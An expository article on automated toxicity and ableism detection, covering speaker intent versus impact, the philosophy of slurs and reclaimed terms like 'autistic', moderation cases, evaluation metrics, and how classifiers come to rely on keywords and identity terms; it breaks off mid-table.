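# Keywords, Speaker Intent and Impact in Automated Toxicity and Ableism Detection

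## What a classifier judges: wording, intent and impact

Toxicity detection is the automatic labelling of text as harmful or harmless. Publishers and platforms use it to hide comments, help moderators review them or warn the person typing, and AI developers use it to filter training data and grade what their models write. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Ableism detection, a younger and much smaller field, looks for speech that devalues disabled people. In both fields, the software receives text, but whether that text is harmful depends partly on things outside it, such as who wrote it and who will read it.

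Four sentences show the difficulty. Three are made up and contain "aspie", a nickname from Asperger's syndrome, which American psychiatry merged into the autism diagnosis in 2013. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) call the word outdated and controversial, but note that people still use it to describe themselves or as a joke. The fourth, with its opening "Wow" removed, comes from a set of 200 social media comments that Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) put together for *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* to test moderation software.

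| Name | Sentence | What the speaker is doing | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | "Don't bother asking him, he's just an aspie." | Belittling a man | The man, and autistic people who read it |
| The self-description | "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out." | Describing themselves | Probably nobody, though some autistic readers dislike the word |
| The quotation | "My boss says aspies can't manage people. He's wrong." | Reporting a claim in order to reject it | Perhaps a reader stung by the boss's claim, though the writer is on their side |
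| The compliment | "You're so brave for living with a disability." | Praising someone | The disabled person who receives the praise |

The insult and the self-description share one conspicuous word and almost nothing else. The compliment contains no offensive word, and whoever says it most likely means well, but disabled participants in the study by Phutane and colleagues explained why it hurts. One asked, "What choice do I have?" Another wrote that most disabled people do not want pity, or encouragement for things like grocery shopping that anyone might do.

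### Intent and impact

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes three acts that a speaker can perform with a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, asking or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them. In Austin's example, a man performs a locutionary act when he says "Shoot her!", using "her" to refer to a particular woman. His illocutionary act is urging or ordering the hearer to shoot. If his words persuade the hearer, he has also performed the perlocutionary act of persuading them.

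A listener can understand one of these acts without understanding the next. A person who hears "It is going to charge" may understand every word without knowing whether it is a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether a speaker can perform the act just by saying that they are doing it. A speaker can warn you by saying "I warn you that...", but saying "I convince you that..." is not enough to convince you.

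**Speaker intent** is what the speaker was trying to do with the utterance, including both the illocutionary act and any effect the speaker was aiming at. The definition includes intended effects so that it covers insults. Saying "I insult you" does not insult anyone, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves insulting off its list of speech acts. But someone who says "he's just an aspie" is clearly trying to lower the man's standing, and any useful notion of intent has to include that. Austin insisted on the difference between attempting an act and succeeding at it, so an insult that its target shrugs off was still an insult in intent.

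**Impact** is the effect of an utterance on the people it concerns, whether or not the speaker meant it. This is a slice of what Austin called perlocution, which covered effects on the feelings, thoughts or actions of the audience, the speaker or anyone else. Austin allowed explicitly that an effect may occur when the speaker did not intend it, or even intended to avoid it. (The encyclopedia entry describes perlocutions more narrowly, as the characteristic aims of speech acts. Hurting people is not a characteristic aim of praising them, so on that reading the harm in the compliment would drop out of view. Impact needs Austin's wider sense.)

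Austin set quotation aside as a special case, along with acting and poetry. Philosophers usually distinguish using a word or claim from **mentioning** it, which means quoting or discussing it without asserting it. The quotation in the table contains a complete ableist claim, which the writer denies. Much counterspeech, meaning speech that answers hateful speech, works this way, because it is hard to rebut a remark without repeating some of it. In one comment that Phutane and colleagues collected, the writer points out, mostly in capitals, that "m\*dget" is a slur and affects people with dwarfism to this day. Disabled participants did not consider the comment ableist, even though it contains the slur.

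Intent and impact, unlike wording, can't be read directly from the text. A labeller has to infer intent from the sentence and its context. To judge impact, the labeller can either ask the people affected, who may disagree with each other, or guess how they would answer.

### Toxicity and ableism

People dispute whether a label should rest on wording, intent or impact, and the standard definitions do not settle it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines **toxicity** as a comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation, and describes the scores as reflecting the "perceived impact" of a text. As written, this is partly an impact standard, though an odd one, because the impact it refers to is someone leaving, and that could be anyone.

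Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for the people who labelled Perspective's training data let them call a comment toxic for rudeness alone, or for its expected effect alone, although the public definition requires both. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on people leaving. Readers also react differently to the same text. The compliment, for example, isn't rude, and whether it drives a reader away probably depends on whether that reader is disabled.

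**Ableism** has a different kind of definition. In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) gave the people labelling their collection of Reddit sentences about autism a definition from the Center for Disability Rights, an advocacy organisation. It describes ableism as beliefs or practices that devalue and discriminate against disabled people, often on the assumption that they "need to be 'fixed'". This definition does not require rudeness or hostility, so a courteous sentence can meet it.

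The assumption about fixing belongs to the **medical model**, which treats disability as a deficit or illness in the person, to be treated or cured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disability*, writers use the distinction between impairment and disability to tell this model from its usual rival, the social model. Roughly, an impairment is a feature of someone's body or mind, and on the social model disability is the disadvantage that society adds by how it treats people with impairments. For autism, many writers oppose the medical model by appealing to **neurodiversity**, the view that all neurotypes (roughly, kinds of brain) are valid forms of human diversity. The opposite belief, that the typical brain is the normal one and other brains fall short of it, is called neuronormativity.

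These ideas determine how sentences are labelled. A sentence calling autism an illness in need of a cure counts as ableist under the definition above, even if its wording is clinical and inoffensive. An autistic person who writes "I need therapy" also uses medical vocabulary, but Rizvi and colleagues told their annotators to mark such sentences as not ableist. Their training session also contrasted "I am not autistic", a statement of fact, with "At least I am not autistic", in which two otherwise harmless words imply relief, as though being autistic were shameful. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that autistic people themselves disagree about what counts as anti-autistic, so the definition reduces disagreement over labels but doesn't end it.

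### Two kinds of system

A **toxicity classifier** is a model trained for moderation, usually on a large number of comments that people have labelled. Perspective is the best known, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's Moderation API do similar work. The classifier takes a sentence or short text on its own and returns a number. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a developer submits a comment and gets back a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0. Perspective also scores insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes separately. The website's operator then picks a threshold, say 0.8, and hides or reviews comments that score above it.

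Hartmann and colleagues point out that a toxicity score does not correspond to severity, to agreement among annotators or to how common toxic comments are. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean "very toxic" or "90% of readers would find this toxic". The score also does not depend on anything about the speaker beyond what the text reveals. "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out" gets the same score whether an autistic woman posts it in a support forum or a teenager writes it to imitate an autistic woman.

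Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. So much of the evidence depends on the service that it will remain relevant for a while after that. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it.

The other kind of system is a **prompted LLM**, a general large language model that someone asks in plain language to label a text. The input is whatever that person puts in the prompt. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues asked for a 1 if a sentence was ableist toward autistic people and a 0 otherwise, with an explanation of under five words. Phutane and colleagues asked for ratings of toxicity and ableism from 1 to 10 plus a rationale, and deliberately did not define either term. A prompt in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) gives the model the role of an autistic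 person and includes the sentences before and after the one to be labelled. A prompt can also include labelled examples, known as in-context examples.

A prompted LLM can receive context that Perspective cannot, and it returns reasons along with a label. Those reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the label. Rizvi and colleagues report a case in which Llama-3 labelled a sentence ableist but also generated a statement that the sentence had nothing to do with autism.

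The two kinds are no longer clearly separate. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias* includes among its annotators LLaMA Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, two language models that their developers tuned for safety work.

### Counting the errors

Researchers score either kind of system against **reference labels**, the labels that people gave to the same texts. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comments and found 100 of them harmful, and a classifier flags 150. (The numbers are invented.)

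| | Harmful, according to people | Harmless, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Classifier passes it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 harmless comments that the classifier flags are **false alarms**, and the 40 harmful ones that it passes are **misses**. **Precision** is the share of flags that are right, 60 out of 150, or 0.40. **Recall** is the share of harmful comments that the classifier catches, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The **F1** score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

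F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

Counting correct answers can be misleading when harmful texts are rare, as they often are. The classifier gets 870 out of 1,000 comments right, but a program that approved every comment would get 900 right. In AUTALIC, only about a tenth of the sentences are ableist by majority vote.

**Kappa** deals with the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The classifier flags 15% of comments and people call 10% harmful, so two labellers working at random at those rates would both say "harmful" 1.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.10) and both say "harmless" 76.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.90). That makes 78% agreement by luck. The observed agreement is 87%, and kappa is the share of the remaining room that the classifier has covered:

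kappa = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. The program that passes everything scores exactly 0.

Kappa also measures agreement between people, who often disagree about ableism. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* reports a kappa of 0.59 between members of its research team who sorted ableist comments into implicit and explicit ones. The AUTALIC annotators, working in groups of three, averaged 0.25 on a version of the measure for more than two labellers. A "miss" against labels like those can mean that the model matched one annotator's label but not the other two's.

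A crude keyword filter might flag any text containing "aspie". If the reference labels mark two of the four sentences, the insult and the compliment, as harmful and the other two as harmless, this filter correctly flags the insult, wrongly flags the self-description and the quotation, and misses the compliment. Its precision is 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.40. Its kappa is −0.5, which means it agrees with the labels less often than expected by chance.

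### The claim to be tested

Rizvi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Keywords* that language models asked to find ableism largely match surface keywords, while human annotators weigh the context, the speaker's identity and intent, and the possible impact on autistic people. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish dataset on stigma around stuttering, already repeats this as an established finding. For hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues report similar errors in Perspective, which flags counterspeech and misses implicit hate (speech that demeans a group without slurs or openly hostile words).

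A classifier's errors alone don't establish their cause. A **keyword cue** is a word or short phrase that shifts a classifier's label largely regardless of how it is used. Suppose a classifier doesn't flag a sentence that calls autism an illness. Two explanations predict this result. The sentence may contain no keyword cue, or the classifier may have learned the medical model of disability from its training data and so treat the sentence as ordinary description. In the second case, the error comes from a learned view of disability rather than from reliance on particular words.

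The part of the claim about people also needs evidence, since annotators can skim for bad words too. For a system like Perspective, part of the claim is true by construction, because the classifier has no information about the speaker to consider. Prompted LLMs are a more interesting test. If the neighbouring sentences show that the writer is autistic, or is quoting someone in order to disagree, and the model still bases its label on the word, then missing information is a much weaker explanation.

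## Whether a label should rest on wording, intent or impact

Criticizing a model for matching keywords assumes that the label should depend on something else. That seems obvious for most words but less so for the worst slurs, where some philosophers and some platform rules treat the word alone as enough.

### Wording

The noun "slur" refers to an expression that is derogatory by convention, while the verb refers to something one person does to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out that a person can slur someone without using language. Under a wording standard, only the noun sense matters, so any text that contains a slur gets the label, no matter who wrote it or why.

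The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore gave this standard a theoretical basis in *Slurring Words* (2013), although they were explaining why slurs offend, not writing rules for moderators. They argued for prohibitionism, the view that slurs offend because people prohibit them, not because of what the words mean. If the prohibition covers the word itself, a slur should offend even in a denial, a question or a quotation, because all of these involve saying it. "He's not a jerk" insults nobody, but if you replace "jerk" with an ethnic slur for Italians, the sentence still expresses contempt for Italians, as Cepollaro, Jorba and Petrolini (2026) explain in *The Case of 'Autistic'*. The contempt also remains in a question or after "if". Beaver and Stanley, who have a different explanation, note that some effects of slurs persist even in quotation, which normally blocks this sort of meaning.

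A classifier that flags a real slur inside a denial or a quotation may be detecting something that bothers human readers too, so the flag isn't necessarily a misreading of the sentence.

Elisabeth Camp objected that prohibition can't fully explain why slurs offend, since people also prohibit swear words, which are not slurs. Besides, people presumably banned slurs because something was already wrong with them. Hedger argues in *Meaning and Racial Slurs* that the offensiveness is part of what the words mean. This dispute matters less for moderation than it might seem, because on either theory the offence comes with the word, so a rule against the word would catch it. The main exception is quotation, since people who quote a word are usually not asserting what it means.

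Lepore (2022) has since revised the account in *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations*, tracing the offence to particular "articulations" of a slur, meaning its sound or spelling, and not to the slur itself. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, add that merely producing a slur is often taboo. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound gives offence because hearers recognise it as a particular word, and that this better explains how words become slurs or stop being slurs. Moderators face a version of this question whenever someone writes "m\*dget". The asterisk should reduce the offence if the spelling causes it, but probably makes little difference if readers still recognise the word.

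The practical case for a wording rule is simpler. People can find out in advance what they may not write, moderators don't have to guess at motives, and very basic software can apply the rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers take this approach, banning slurs "in any context", including uses that the company allows in ordinary posts. That seems reasonable for advertisements, because few need a slur and an advertiser whose ad is wrongly flagged can rewrite it.

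A list of words goes out of date, however. In January 2024 Meta added the Kenyan word "tugeges" to its list of slurs and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu" (the Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group). A year later a Facebook user wrote that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", meaning his or her supporters. Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. The case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Board found that many Kenyans now used the word to mock blind political loyalty, whatever the voter's ethnicity, and that it should not have counted as a slur. Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment five months after it was posted.

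Kenya's social cohesion agency did warn in June 2024 against using the word for political opponents, because it "demeans and dehumanizes people". But it did not treat the word as hate speech, and an automatic filter can't draw that kind of distinction.

### A diagnosis, an insult and an identity

"Autistic" is harder to handle with a keyword list than "tugeges" because its uses vary at any given time as well as from year to year. Cepollaro and colleagues describe three of these uses.

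The first is medical. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler introduced the term around 1911 for a group of symptoms related to schizophrenia, and psychiatrists now use it for people on the autism spectrum.

The second is as an insult, which works in two ways. It can demean an autistic person for being autistic, as in a Reddit user's report that a friend says "shut up autistic". It can also attribute to someone the bad qualities that the stereotype gives autistic people, as when a user on a gaming forum dismisses another's post with "OP is autistic" ("OP" is the original poster). The speaker there presumably thinks the target is not autistic, but speakers can be wrong about this. In an exchange that Cepollaro and colleagues take from a blog (the blogger may have invented it), one person asks whether another is "fucking autistic", and the other answers that they are in the middle of being diagnosed.

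The third use is proud self-description. A **reclaimed term** is a word with a derogatory history that members of the targeted group use for themselves, usually to take away its power to hurt or to express solidarity. "Autistic" is an unusual example because people who reclaim it are responding to its use as an insult and also rejecting "person with autism", a phrase that others introduced out of respect. To many autistic people, the phrase implies that autism is something bad, because polite speakers see no need to separate a person from a neutral trait such as being female.

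Cepollaro and colleagues conclude that "autistic" is not a pejorative term but has widespread pejorative uses. Slurs typically have a neutral counterpart, as "Italian" is for the slur in their example. "Autistic" has no separate counterpart because it is already the neutral word. A rule can tell people to replace the slur with "Italian", but there is no equivalent replacement for "autistic", and even the best-known alternative offends some of the people it describes.

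The same authors contrast "autistic" with "retarded", which also began as a scientific term but later lost its descriptive use. They suggest that a word like "autistic" could lose its descriptive use too if it became common enough as an insult. A rule based on wording therefore works tolerably for "retarded" today and badly for "autistic", though this could change. "Aspie" seems closer to "autistic", since people still use it to describe themselves.

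### Intent

Under an intent standard, quoting a slur, reporting it or applying it to oneself is harmless, even though the word is there.

The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, published in 2013, contains a detailed legal version of this idea, a six-part test for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. The last column below has been added to the test to show roughly where someone applying it would have to look.

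| Part | What a court considers | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | Outside the text |
| Speaker | The speaker's position, especially their standing with the audience | Outside the text |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness are not enough | Inferred from the text and the circumstances |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the speech was, its style and its arguments | In the text |
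| Extent | The size of the audience, how public the speech was and how often it was repeated | Mostly in the publisher's or platform's records |
| Likelihood | Whether the speech had a reasonable probability of causing action against the group, and how soon | Outside the text |

According to the *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement is a crime only if it meets all six parts of its test, so bad intent is necessary but not sufficient. A program given only the sentence has good evidence on one of the six parts and some evidence on intent.

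The Rabat Plan's test deals with national, racial or religious hatred, which leaves out disability, and its threshold is high because a conviction restricts free expression. It was never meant for comment sections. The plan distinguishes criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and from speech that deserves no sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. "You're so brave for living with a disability" could only belong in the last group. Requiring proof of intent makes sense before a court punishes someone, but less sense when a label only prompts a moderator to review a comment.

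Platforms have adopted a looser version. Meta's *Hateful conduct* rules for ordinary posts list disability among the characteristics they protect, and prohibit content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", which is a wording standard with a claim about impact built into it. The exceptions depend on intent. People may use slurs to condemn or report on them, to refer to themselves, or "in an empowering way", as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the content.

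Meta allows removal in doubtful cases because intent isn't visible and people can easily disclaim it, for example by adding "just joking" to an insult. The rule makes it harder to get away with this, but the burden falls on people who use reclaimed words sincerely, because their posts can look just like attacks.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a post whose author stated their intent explicitly. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to demean effeminate men. In a caption in Arabic and English, the user explained that they had been abused with one of the words, did not condone using the words, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

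Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn. The first, who was handling a complaint about nudity, left it up. The second removed it as hate speech, and the third restored it after the user appealed. The fourth removed it again, and the fifth upheld the removal. The post came back only because a Meta employee happened to flag it for an internal review, which found no violation.

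The Board called the removal a clear error. It held that users don't have to state their intention if the context makes it plain, and that stating it isn't always enough. Here the user's statement and the context showed the same intent, so hidden intent can't explain the removal. Meta couldn't explain it because its moderators don't record their reasons. But it told the Board that the removals were based on the pictures containing two particular words, which looks a lot like keyword matching done by people.

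The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. In one, an Ecuadorian affectionately called a friend "my cholo", a term with a history of use against indigenous and mestizo people. Meta acknowledges in its own *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that it removed all five in error. Because users appealed these cases and the Board selected them, they show that the exceptions keep failing but not how often.

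Some of the organisations that the Board consulted about the Arabic post said that even when a speaker sincerely reclaims a slur, some of the audience may still hear it as a slur. A label based on intent does not account for the effect on those listeners.

### Impact

Research on microaggressions, the everyday slights that members of marginalised groups experience, relies on an impact standard. For disability, this research began with a very small study. *Ableist Microaggressions, Disability Characteristics, and Nondominant Identities* recounts that in 2010 Keller and Galgay ran two focus groups with 12 disabled people in total. They identified eight kinds of microaggression. One is helplessness, the assumption that a disabled person needs help. Another is patronization, which includes praising disabled people for almost anything they do.

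The compliment is a classic example of patronization. *Nothing Micro About It*, a later study of social media, interviewed 20 disabled users and sorted the slights they described into 12 types. It uses the same compliment, "You're so inspirational," as its example of patronization and infantilization.

The argument for counting such remarks is that good intentions don't undo their effect. *Microaggressions against Women with Visible and Invisible Disabilities* omits "perceived" before "microaggressions" as unnecessary, and counts a remark as a slight if a woman experienced it as one. Ressa and Danforth add that microaggressions have a cumulative effect. That is plausible, and it explains why a remark that sounds trivial to the speaker can be wearing for someone who has heard it a hundred times. But it makes labelling difficult, because a classifier is usually given a single sentence, and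 harm that comes from repetition isn't a property of any single sentence.

An impact standard also covers harm to people outside the conversation. Cepollaro and colleagues quote a man on a forum whose mother had just died and who worried that he was grieving wrongly, as if he were "autistic or something". Another user reassured him that he was acting normally and that "this time you aren't being autistic". Neither user wanted to hurt anyone, and the reply is kind to the man it addresses. But an autistic reader would learn that both users find it reassuring not to be autistic.

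The main objection to basing labels on impact is that impact varies between listeners. Cepollaro and colleagues quote a parent who cringes when people call their son "the autistic", while many autistic adults dislike "person with autism". A labeller who marked every expression that hurts somebody would have to flag both. Complaints can also be insincere. The owner of the Arabic-language account told the Oversight Board that homophobic trolls had been mass-reporting its posts. If a platform took every complaint as evidence of harm, those trolls could block posts by reporting them.

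Defenders of the standard can answer the second problem by counting only the reactions of the people the speech is about, which excludes the trolls. This doesn't solve the first problem, because autistic people disagree with each other, and it is unclear whether parents should count. It would probably be more honest to report how many members of the group a sentence would hurt, and how badly, instead of a yes or no. But that is expensive, and most systems are built to give one answer.

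### How the standard changes the score

The best standard depends on what the label is for. A platform has good reason to consider intent before punishing a speaker. A study of what disabled people endure online should count impact, since an intent standard would miss much of it. A wording rule is defensible for a short list of words with almost no innocent uses, in settings where a false alarm does little harm.

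For measurement, the consequence is that the same model can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Applied to the four sentences about "aspies" and disability, and supposing that "aspie" is on the list of forbidden words, the standards give these reference labels:

| Sentence | By wording | By intent | By impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| The self-description | Harmful | Harmless | Probably harmless |
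| The quotation | Harmful | Harmless | Probably harmless |
| The compliment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

The filter that flags every "aspie" gets all four right by wording, two by intent and one by impact. A model that flags only the insult gets two right by wording, four by intent and three by impact. A model that flags the insult and the compliment gets one right by wording, three by intent and four by impact. Each has a perfect score by one standard, so their ranking depends as much on who chose the labels as on the models themselves. The standards are harder to separate in real datasets, because the instructions to annotators often mix them.

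Errors that look like keyword dependence may also occur because the model applies a different standard from the labels. If the reference labels follow impact and a model does not flag the compliment, it may have correctly identified the speaker's good intentions without accounting for impact. The self-description and the quotation are better tests because intent and impact mostly lead to the same label, and only the wording suggests a different one. If a model flags them, the error is harder to explain by a difference in standards, unless the word is one that people find offensive in any use.

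## How classifiers come to depend on keywords

Developers train a toxicity classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled, rather than giving it a list of forbidden words. Training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. If a word appears mostly in harmful posts, a model that relies on the word will classify most posts containing it correctly, and it will score as well on them as a model that took account of their meaning. Biased annotators make the problem worse by mislabelling posts, but a classifier can come to depend on keywords even when every label is correct.

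### Data collected by keyword search

Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 0.1%, finding 1,000 abusive tweets would mean labelling about a million. Researchers therefore look where they expect abuse, often by searching for particular words, and the search terms then affect which posts end up in the dataset.

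Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. They looked most closely at what was then by far the most widely used dataset in the field, about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected with 17 search terms and published in 2016. Many of the tweets were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football, and these were very often sexist. As a result, "football" and "announcer" appear in the dataset almost only in abusive tweets.

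Wiegand and colleagues found such words by ranking the vocabulary by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, toxic) = log₂ [ p(w, toxic) / (p(w) × p(toxic)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are toxic. (These numbers are invented.) A certain word appears in 200 posts, and 120 of those are toxic. If the word had nothing to do with toxicity, about 20 of the 200 would be toxic. The real figure is six times as high:

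PMI = log₂ [ 0.012 / (0.02 × 0.1) ] = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58

A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative value means that the word is rarer in toxic posts than elsewhere. The highest possible value in this dataset is log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which a word gets if it appears only in toxic posts, even if it appears just once. Ranking words by PMI is therefore not much use without a minimum count.

In a dataset drawn almost at random from Twitter, the ten words with the highest PMI were all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

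To see how this affects a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive. The researchers checked the tweets by hand and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms.

They also removed 25 of these topic words from the dataset, then trained and tested the classifier again. Its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. Those are noticeable drops for about 0.2% of the vocabulary, but the classifier still did fairly well, so it must have had other cues. One may have been the writing of particular users. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a model could score well by learning a few people's style and favourite subjects. Neither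 topic words nor these personal traits carry over to other data. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on the five other datasets, its F1 was between 0.53 and 0.62.

A comparison of six datasets can't show whether the search terms or the platforms caused the differences between them. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) addressed this by taking two samples from the same source, one random and one containing only posts with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random sampling and 0.52 with topic words. On a larger set of comments from another platform, it was 0.34 and 0.29. If F1 is averaged over both classes, as Wiegand and colleagues did, the gaps are about 7 and 3 points, compared with up to 18 points between the original datasets.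 Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than how researchers sample it. But they measured how hard abuse was to detect, not how often a classifier flagged harmless posts about the search topic, so their results don't undermine the football test.

Keyword search doesn't always associate the search terms with the harmful class, either. A term that appeared in every sentence would have a PMI of zero, because it would be just as common in the harmless sentences. To build AUTALIC, Rizvi and colleagues searched Reddit for 20 terms. About half of the 2,400 sentences contain a word beginning with "autis", 144 contain a form of "aspie" and 25 a form of "retard", yet only a tenth of the sentences are ableist. A simple model given only which words each sentence contained reached an F1 of 0.20. This suggests that few words separate the ableist sentences from the rest, although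 the model may have had too little training data, since only about 240 sentences are ableist.

### From word counts to scores

The simple model in that experiment was a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by the words in it and ignores their order. The usual version, logistic regression, gives every word a weight, adds the weights of the words present to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability.

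The invented dataset shows where a weight comes from. Take a model whose only input is whether the word is present. Among the 200 posts that contain it, the odds of toxicity are 120 to 80, or 1.5. Among the other 9,800, they are 880 to 8,920, or about 0.099. The best weight for the word is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

weight = ln(1.5 / 0.0987) ≈ 2.72

The constant is ln(0.0987), or about −2.32. With the word present, the sum is 0.41, which converts to a probability of 0.60, the share of posts with the word that were toxic. Without the word, the probability is 0.09. PMI and the weight are different quantities, but both come from the same counts and rise as a word becomes more concentrated in toxic posts.

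A real bag-of-words model has thousands of words, and their weights depend on each other, but each word still adds the same amount every time it appears, so its weight is purely a keyword cue. If the word is "aspie", it adds 2.72 to the scores of "he's just an aspie", "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out", and a post that quotes a boss's remark about aspies in order to reject it.

A neural network that takes word order into account could do better, since "he's just an" and "I'm an" are easy to tell apart. Whether it learns to use that difference depends on the training data. Suppose "aspie" appears in 120 of 10,000 training posts, and 118 of those are insults. A model that flags all 120 is wrong about only two, so learning the difference would barely reduce its errors. If half of the 120 were self-descriptions, ignoring the context would cause 60 errors, and training would push the model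 much harder towards using it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) offers this explanation for false alarms from a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw: the network could use context, but with too little data it had "no error signal that would require these distinctions".

Wiegand argues in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets also make it hard for classifiers to learn to detect abuse that contains no abusive words. A classifier can also get such cases right for a bad reason. Wiegand and colleagues pointed out that one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets may use a mention of football to detect a sexist remark that contains no insult. On a test set from the same source, the classifier can then appear to be good at detecting implicit hate.

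### Identity terms

The same process affects the names of groups of people, because those names often appear in attacks on them. In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, though only 14% of all posts were abusive. Bias involving these names is probably more harmful than bias involving football.

Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of their classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They counted how often identity terms appeared in the training data, which was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The first two columns below are their figures, and the PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second.

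| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.0 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | −0.2 |

By coincidence, "gay" has the same PMI as the invented word. Nearly 10% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

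The team then tested whether this imbalance caused the false alarms. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, and retrained the classifier. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages instead. They tested all three versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". They then added up the gaps between each term's false alarm rate and the overall rate. The sum was 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the version trained with the harmless passages.

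The control didn't improve, so extra data alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a word's distribution in the training data causes false alarms. But about 70% of the original disparity remained. Either something else contributes to it, or a few thousand encyclopedia passages are not enough to offset the abuse in the comments.

Researchers at Google and Jigsaw, including several from the same team, published two follow-up studies. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used a large test set of real online comments instead of templates, and introduced measures of bias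 that don't depend on a website's choice of threshold.

Disability got attention a little later. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, published Perspective's scores for short sentences beginning "I am":

| How the sentence ends | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "a person with mental illness" | 0.62 |
| "a deaf person" | 0.44 |
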